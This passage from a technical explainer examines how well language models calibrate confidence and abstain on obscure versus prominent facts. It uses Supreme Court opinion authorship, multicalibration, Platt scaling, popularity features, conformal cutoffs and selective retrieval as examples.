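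I-CALM improved this score by 28.7% on average, largely because of a 78% gain for Llama 3, a weak model. The gain for Gemini was 16%. GPT-5 mini scored 8% lower with I-CALM than with the simple cutoff, which prevented more errors and withheld fewer correct answers. For that model, filtering answers by stated confidence would have worked better than asking the model to decide whether to answer.

### Harder questions didn't always bring more refusals

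Zong and colleagues repeated the tests on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions from Google researchers. Every model made far more errors on it than on PopQA, so refusals should have risen sharply. In the table, "permission" is the prompt that simply allows "I don't know".

| Model | Wrong when simply asked: PopQA | Wrong when simply asked: SimpleQA | Declined with permission: PopQA | Declined with permission: SimpleQA | Declined with I-CALM: PopQA | Declined with I-CALM: SimpleQA |
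|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53.3% | 87.3% | 71.0% | 84.3% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.4% | 72.6% | 29.6% | 38.2% | 29.4% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.3% | 94.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 55.3% | 52.4% |

With simple permission to decline, refusals increased, though Gemini's refusals increased much less than its errors. With the full I-CALM prompt, all three models declined less often on the harder set. GPT-5 mini answered 74% of the SimpleQA questions and got 87% of those answers wrong, no better than when it had no option to decline.

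The reason isn't clear. SimpleQA questions tend to be longer and more detailed, which may make them seem familiar even if the model never learned the answers. But that wouldn't explain why simple permission had the opposite effect. SimpleQA also isn't sorted by page views, so the comparison is between easier and harder questions, not strictly between prominent and obscure ones.

These are also small, inexpensive models, and a stronger one might decline more sensibly. It is unclear which model was tested as GPT-5 mini, because the appendix to *I-CALM* lists its technical name as GPT-5.5.

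More reasoning may not help models abstain when they should. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including questions with missing information or false premises. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning were on average 24% worse at abstaining than the versions without it. This result may not carry over to obscure facts, because most of those questions had no good answer, whereas a question about who wrote a forgotten opinion does have one. *I-CALM* doesn't show whether more reasoning helps, because Zong and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini at its lowest reasoning setting.

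## How can calibration be tested and corrected at each level of prominence?

A pooled expected calibration error (ECE) can be zero even when a model's confidence is wrong in opposite directions for prominent and obscure cases. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.80 and gets 90% of the prominent cases right and 70% of an equal number of obscure ones. Its confidence is 10 points too low for the prominent cases and 10 points too high for the obscure ones, and these errors cancel when the cases are pooled.

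A formula that uses only the model's confidence can't fix this, because both groups start at 0.80 and would get the same new number. A formula that also uses prominence could change 0.80 to 0.90 for one group and 0.70 for the other, which would improve the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15. Statisticians call this 0.01 difference the grouping loss, the part of the Brier score that comes from giving the same confidence to groups with different accuracy.

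Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in real data too. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied answers from the open model Qwen3-8B after correcting the confidence scores by topic. Among answers about computer security with a confidence of 70% to 80%, average confidence (76.1%) was close to accuracy (74.7%). But accuracy was 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% when it had not. Average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

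Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) found a milder version of this problem in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*. They asked the open model Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured confidence by how much its repeated answers agreed. The pooled results looked well calibrated, but when the researchers split the people by how many Wikipedia pages link to them, a measure of prominence, calibration was worse for those with fewer links.

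A split by nationality made a much bigger difference. Calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for nearly all Indian and Chinese people. Some of that difference may reflect prominence, but it suggests that other divisions are worth checking too. The estimated grouping loss for these questions was only about 2% of the Brier score, although that estimate is a lower bound. An average over everyone can be small even when the confidence scores for one group are very unreliable.

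### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy at every confidence level within every group on a chosen list. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018, and researchers first used it mainly for groups defined by traits such as sex and race. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues applied it to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024). Their example is a model that is underconfident about the capitals of American states and overconfident about citations for mathematical theorems, but perfectly calibrated overall.

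The error for a group g is

error(g) = Σᵥ P(v | g) × (v − a(v, g))²

where P(v | g) is the share of the group's answers that have confidence v, and a(v, g) is the accuracy of those answers. Perfect multicalibration makes this zero for every group. In practice, researchers accept an error of up to α/P(g), where α is a small tolerance and P(g) is the group's share of all answers.

This allowance is loosest for small groups. With α at 0.001, a group that makes up half the answers can have a typical error of about 4.5 percentage points (the square root of 0.002), while a group that makes up 1% can have an error of about 32 points. If obscure cases are rare in the test set, a model can pass even when its confidence in them is badly wrong.

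Prominence bands are easy to handle because they don't overlap. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) points out that one can split the data into non-overlapping groups and calibrate each separately. Adding groups such as "district court cases" and "cases before 1900" creates overlap, because one case can belong to several groups, and correcting one group may then disturb another.

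The standard algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest error, weighted by how many answers it contains. It shifts the confidence of those answers by their average error, then repeats. Each shift lowers the Brier score on the data used for fitting, but may not lower it on new questions. With 5,000 cases, ten prominence bands and ten confidence levels, the average combination contains only 50 answers, so its measured accuracy can easily be off by 7 percentage points. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this overfitting by correcting larger sets, such as all of a group's answers at or below a given confidence.

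Fedorova and colleagues prove that, with algorithms of this kind, adding groups can lower the Brier score only if the new groups carry information about errors that the existing groups lack. Features of the model's written reasoning met this condition, and adding them to topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four question sets, including PopQA. Prominence bands would help in the same way if, among equally confident answers, those about obscure cases were less accurate.

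The groups can also depend on the model's answer. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) forms groups from question-answer pairs, so obscure cases that a model attributes to a famous judge could have their own group. That group would include Llama 2's unwarranted attributions to Joseph Story.

### Choosing cases for the test

A test of calibration by prominence should start with equal numbers of cases in each band. The product recommendation study, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, appears to have had very unequal groups on Amazon. There, 50.7% of Mistral's recommendations were real overall, compared with 52.1% for users with popular hidden items and 28.2% for users with obscure ones. Those figures imply that only about 6% of the recommendations went to the obscure group, or roughly 18 of the 300 users. Claude's figures imply the same share. The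 large calibration error for obscure items on Amazon was therefore measured on very few users.

Researchers could rank the Supreme Court opinions in their sample by PageRank and divide them into ten equal bands. They would need extra cases at the top, because Dahl and colleagues found that errors fall steeply among the most prominent cases, and a single band could hide most of that change. Random errors in the PageRank scores would still blur the differences between neighbouring bands.

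The bands should also be similar in the age of the cases, the list of possible authors, and how easy the answer is to guess. Researchers can match the first two by pairing each prominent case with an obscure one from the same court and year. They need to match ease of guessing separately. If one justice wrote 18% of the prominent opinions but only 12% of the obscure ones, a model that always named that justice would be 6 percentage points more accurate on the prominent cases without knowing any of them.

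One way to measure guessability is to repeat each question without the case's name and citation, leaving only the court and year. The model's accuracy on this version measures how often it can guess correctly, and its confidence measures how sure it is of a guess. Any change when the name and citation are restored comes from them. This comparison matters because how often a famous answer is right depends on the test. In the "popular trap" in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, the most popular option was always wrong, whereas guessing a prolific justice is sometimes right.

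Invented cases can serve as a group with no prominence. Dahl and colleagues asked models whether such cases existed. For a fuller test, researchers could ask who wrote the opinions. Any name the model gives would be wrong, so its average confidence in those names equals its overconfidence. To make the invented case names realistic, researchers could recombine parties from real cases of the same court and decade, then check that the new case doesn't exist.

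Tests with invented items can't replace tests with obscure real ones. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models on 750 questions about fabricated entities and 750 about obscure facts. Models that did well on one set tended to do well on the other. However, their main score combines calibration with restraint and, apart from calibration, gives 0.75 points for a refusal and only 0.45 for a correct, unhedged answer. This is a strange incentive for obscure facts because models sometimes know them, and 23.6% of the replies to those questions were unhedged and correct. Reporting accuracy, refusals and confidence separately avoids the problem.

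### What to measure in each band

Calibration tests should include confidence scores only when the model gives a substantive answer. Şenol and colleagues told models to report a confidence of 0 if they hadn't answered the question. The models did so in 6.9% to 79.6% of their refusals, with a median of 35.6%. Many of the other refusals came with a confidence of 1, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 often gave values such as 0.95. These high values may reflect confidence in the refusal itself, so scoring them as confidence in an answer would wrongly count those refusals as extreme overconfidence.

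For the substantive answers, the most useful number is the signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy. Unlike the ECE, it shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, and it needs less data. Its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of confidence minus correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and n is the number of answers. The table gives this standard error for a band of 500 answers that all have the same confidence.

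| Accuracy in the band | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 points | ±4.4 points |
| 20% | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| 5% | 1.0 point | ±1.9 points |

A comparison between two bands is less precise. With 500 answers per band and accuracy near 50% in both, the difference between the bands' gaps has a standard error of 3.2 points, so a study could detect a difference of 10 points but would often miss one of 3. Refusals reduce precision further because they leave fewer answers.

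The ECE is much noisier at this size. With ten bins of 50 answers, a perfectly calibrated model whose true chance of being right is always 50% would have an average ECE of nearly 0.06 through luck alone, before any bias correction. Plotting accuracy against confidence within each band is still worthwhile, perhaps with only four or five bins, because overconfidence in some answers can cancel out underconfidence in others and leave a signed gap of zero.

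The AUROC within each band shows whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones among similarly prominent cases. A pooled AUROC can be high just because the model is less confident about obscure cases. Estimating the AUROC precisely also requires enough right answers. If its true value is 0.70, the standard error is about 0.02 in a band with 250 right answers out of 500, but about 0.07 with only 20. GPT-4 correctly named who wrote appeals court opinions about 4% of the time, which would give 20 right answers in 500. The AUROC is undefined for invented cases because no answer is right.

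Xia and colleagues tested ten confidence measures on PopQA, and their results show why both numbers are needed. The table gives averages for the instruction-tuned models.

| Measure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Score | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Attention Score | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| SAPLMA | 0.13 | 0.88 |

Hidden Score had one of the two lowest calibration errors but ranked answers barely better than chance. Sequence likelihood, the probability of the words in the answer, ranked answers well but had a high calibration error. Rescaling might fix that error, but it couldn't improve Hidden Score's ranking.

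A plot of error against coverage shows how useful the confidence ranking is to a user. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers when it withholds answers below a confidence cutoff. In a band of 500 cases with 100 right answers, a perfect ranking would let the system answer 20% of the questions without an error. If confidence carried no information, about 80% of the answers would be wrong at any coverage. The model's own refusals count as withheld at every cutoff, so a model that refuses often is compared with others at the same coverage.

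### What the Stanford data already allow

Dahl and colleagues released model responses for 5,000 Supreme Court cases, enough for ten PageRank bands of 500 cases each. Researchers could also use the data to match cases by year and to measure how often each justice's name is correct by chance. The questions about whether a case exists already include about 1,000 invented cases for each level of court.

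The released files may not include the ten extra samples per question. The study reports just over 200,000 queries per model, which is about enough to ask each question once with each of the two prompts, and the samples would add many more. If the samples are missing, anyone could still measure accuracy and refusals in each band, but not sampling agreement.

Other parts of the test need new queries, including prompts with the case's name removed, questions about who wrote invented opinions, and requests for stated confidence. The models also date from 2023, so learning anything about current ones would require a new run.

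### Rescaling confidence

The simplest correction is to fit a curve that turns the model's raw confidence into a better estimate of its accuracy. Dahl and colleagues used Platt scaling, which in its usual form is

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(A + Bc))

where c is the raw confidence, and A and B are numbers chosen to fit answers already marked right or wrong. The pooled ECE fell for all four models.

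| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.421 | 0.035 | 0.386 |
| GPT-4 | 0.190 | 0.033 | 0.157 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.099 | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.008 |

Llama 2 improved the most, but only because rescaling pushed all its confidence scores below 0.3. Such low scores are reasonable for a model that got 88% of the questions wrong, and they would at least give users reason to doubt its answers. But a user who accepted only answers with confidence above 0.5 would get none. The other three models remained poorly calibrated between 0.2 and 0.4.

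Platt scaling leaves the AUROC unchanged as long as the slope B is positive. A single curve fitted to all cases can't correct errors that cancel out between prominent and obscure cases.

Dahl and colleagues also give rescaled errors for each question and court level. For GPT-4's answers about authors, the ECE was 0.003 or less at all three levels. A single curve for all questions would be unlikely to do so well, so they probably fitted a separate curve for each combination of question and court level. That would be a crude form of calibration within groups, using court level as a proxy for prominence. GPT-4's average confidence would then be close to its true accuracy at each level. The appendix doesn't mention testing the curves on cases not used to fit them, so the errors might be larger on new cases.

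In their study of birth dates and similar facts, Chen and colleagues also calibrated each group separately. They used a decision tree to find groups of questions that the model represents similarly, and this improved both the Brier score and the grouping loss. The method can find groups that nobody defined in advance, but it needs access to the model's internal activity, which most commercial models don't provide.

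### Adding popularity to the estimate

Ni and colleagues used confidence and popularity to train a small neural network to predict whether an answer is right, instead of fitting a separate curve for each group. They trained one network for each combination of model and question set, using half the questions, and tested it on the other half. With all three popularity measures (the item's popularity, the answer's popularity, and the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both), the average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.356 to 0.050. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254.

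Popularity accounts for little of the drop in ECE. Training the same network on confidence alone lowered the ECE to 0.052, and isotonic regression, a standard method that fits a rising curve to confidence, lowered it to 0.038. Popularity did help the network separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the number of shared articles to confidence raised the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877.

The gain from adding popularity to a model's confidence depended on the type of popularity. Ni and colleagues turned each estimate into a yes-or-no prediction of whether the answer was right, then measured how often the prediction was correct. With confidence alone, it was correct 77.1% of the time. Adding the item's popularity raised this to only 77.9%, the answer's popularity to 78.7%, and the number of shared articles to 82.6%. PageRank measures the item's popularity, so adding it to a model's confidence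 might bring only a small gain. A closer equivalent to shared articles would be the number of documents that name both the case and the judge the model gave.

Counting shared articles is also close to checking the answer. If no Wikipedia article mentions both a film and the director that a model named, the answer is probably wrong. For films, the count alone predicted correctness better (87.6%) than the model's confidence did (81.9%). The count is useful, but it is outside evidence about the answer and doesn't show that the model's confidence contained more information than people had realised.

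In the main tests, the researchers balanced right and wrong answers when accuracy was very high or low. The next table uses the original mix instead and shows the results of applying a trained network to a different model or question set.

| Tested on | ECE, confidence only | ECE, with shared articles | AUROC, confidence only | AUROC, with shared articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and question set | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.835 | 0.876 |
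| Different model | 0.114 | 0.106 | 0.830 | 0.861 |
| Different question set | 0.137 | 0.147 | 0.828 | 0.845 |

When the correction was tested on a different question set from the one it was trained on, such as players' birthplaces after training on film directors, the ECE was more than three times as high. Including popularity made the ECE slightly worse. The ranking of answers worsened less, though the benefit of including popularity shrank by more than half. A correction fitted to famous films therefore can't be trusted to give accurate probabilities for court cases unless it is rescaled using a sample of graded legal answers.

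Ni and colleagues also had the models estimate all three kinds of popularity themselves. Using these estimates raised the share of correct predictions from 77.1% to 79.0%, less than a third of the gain from the outside measures, which raised it to 83.7%. GPT-3.5's predictions about films got worse, falling from 78.6% to 75.2% correct. These results measure the estimates' usefulness rather than their accuracy, but they give little reason to prefer the estimates when a public count is available.

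None of these tests reports calibration separately for popular and obscure items. Opposite errors in the two groups could still cancel out in the pooled ECE of 0.050, which is the problem a correction using popularity should solve.

### Why a cutoff can't rescue a weak signal

Another approach leaves the confidence scores unchanged and discards answers below a cutoff. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* set its cutoffs by conformal prediction, which uses a separate set of examples to guarantee a chosen rate. The study took recommendations for 100 other users, kept the ones that were real products, and found the confidence level that 80% to 95% of them reached. If new users are similar, the same cutoff should keep about that share of their real products.

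The guarantee does not limit how many invented items get through, and the cutoffs kept invented and real items at similar rates. The largest improvement was for GPT-OSS on Yelp, where the hallucination rate fell by 1.65 points, from 38.7% to 37.0%. With Mistral on Amazon, the strictest cutoff raised the rate from 49.3% to 50.0%.

A little algebra shows why. Let h be the share of recommendations that are invented, R the share of real items that the cutoff keeps, and F the share of invented items that it keeps. The hallucination rate among the remaining items is

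hF / (hF + (1 − h)R)

If confidence has the same distribution for real and invented items, F equals R at every cutoff, and the expression reduces to h. A stricter cutoff then removes more items without lowering the share of invented ones in the list. Rescaling the scores or choosing the cutoff by a better method can't help, because F would still equal R.

GPT-OSS on Yelp came close to this. If the strictest cutoff kept 80% of the real items, as intended, it also kept about 74% of the invented ones, judging by the published rates. Halving a 50% hallucination rate while keeping 80% of the real items would require a cutoff that keeps only 27% of the invented ones.

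Lowering the cutoff for obscure items wouldn't solve this either. If confidence can't separate right from wrong answers within a prominence band, filtering by prominence works only by dropping the whole band, including its right answers. The alternative is to bring in new information.

### Looking up the obscure cases

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues propose a system that answers from memory when a question concerns a popular entity and retrieves a document otherwise. They set the popularity cutoff separately for each type of question, because a model may know a person's occupation but not their birthplace. A misleading document can lead a model to change an answer it would have got right, so retrieving one every time isn't always better.

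Let p be the chance that the model is right from memory, r its chance of being right after a search, and k the cost of searching, measured on the same scale. A search pays when

r − p > k

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly when it searches. If it has a 98% chance of naming the author of the *Amistad* opinion without searching, a search would slightly lower that chance. If it has only a 4% chance of naming the author of an appeals court opinion, a search would raise that chance by 91 percentage points. Searching only for cases below a popularity cutoff works if accuracy without searching falls as cases become more obscure and accuracy with searching doesn't fall as fast.

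The second condition can fail because, as Dahl and colleagues warn, retrieval depends heavily on finding the right document, and a database may contain conflicting information. A search for *Smith v. United States* could return the wrong case, though a full citation would usually prevent that.

Other systems search when the model is uncertain. *Retrieve Only When It Needs* (Ding et al., 2024) triggers a search when a model's answers are inconsistent, including across languages. This can catch gaps in a model's knowledge of famous items that a popularity cutoff would miss. For example, *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* has a very high citation count, so a system using a PageRank cutoff would answer from memory even if the model had never learned who wrote the opinion.

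Searching only when a model is uncertain misses errors that the model repeats consistently. Llama 2 named appeals court judges with an average confidence of about 0.66 and was almost always wrong. A rule to search whenever confidence fell below 0.5 would have missed many of those errors, while a popularity cutoff could have sent nearly all the cases to a search. Combining uncertainty and popularity, as Ni and colleagues do in their estimator, would give a better estimate of p than either alone if the estimator were calibrated on similar questions.

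For court cases, a popularity trigger may save little work. A system that looks up a case's PageRank in the Caselaw Access Project has already found its record, and the same collection contains the opinion, usually with the author's name at the top. The system could read the name there, and a missing record would strongly suggest that the citation is invented. A popularity trigger is more useful in fields where page-view counts are easy to get but reliable documents are slow or expensive to find.
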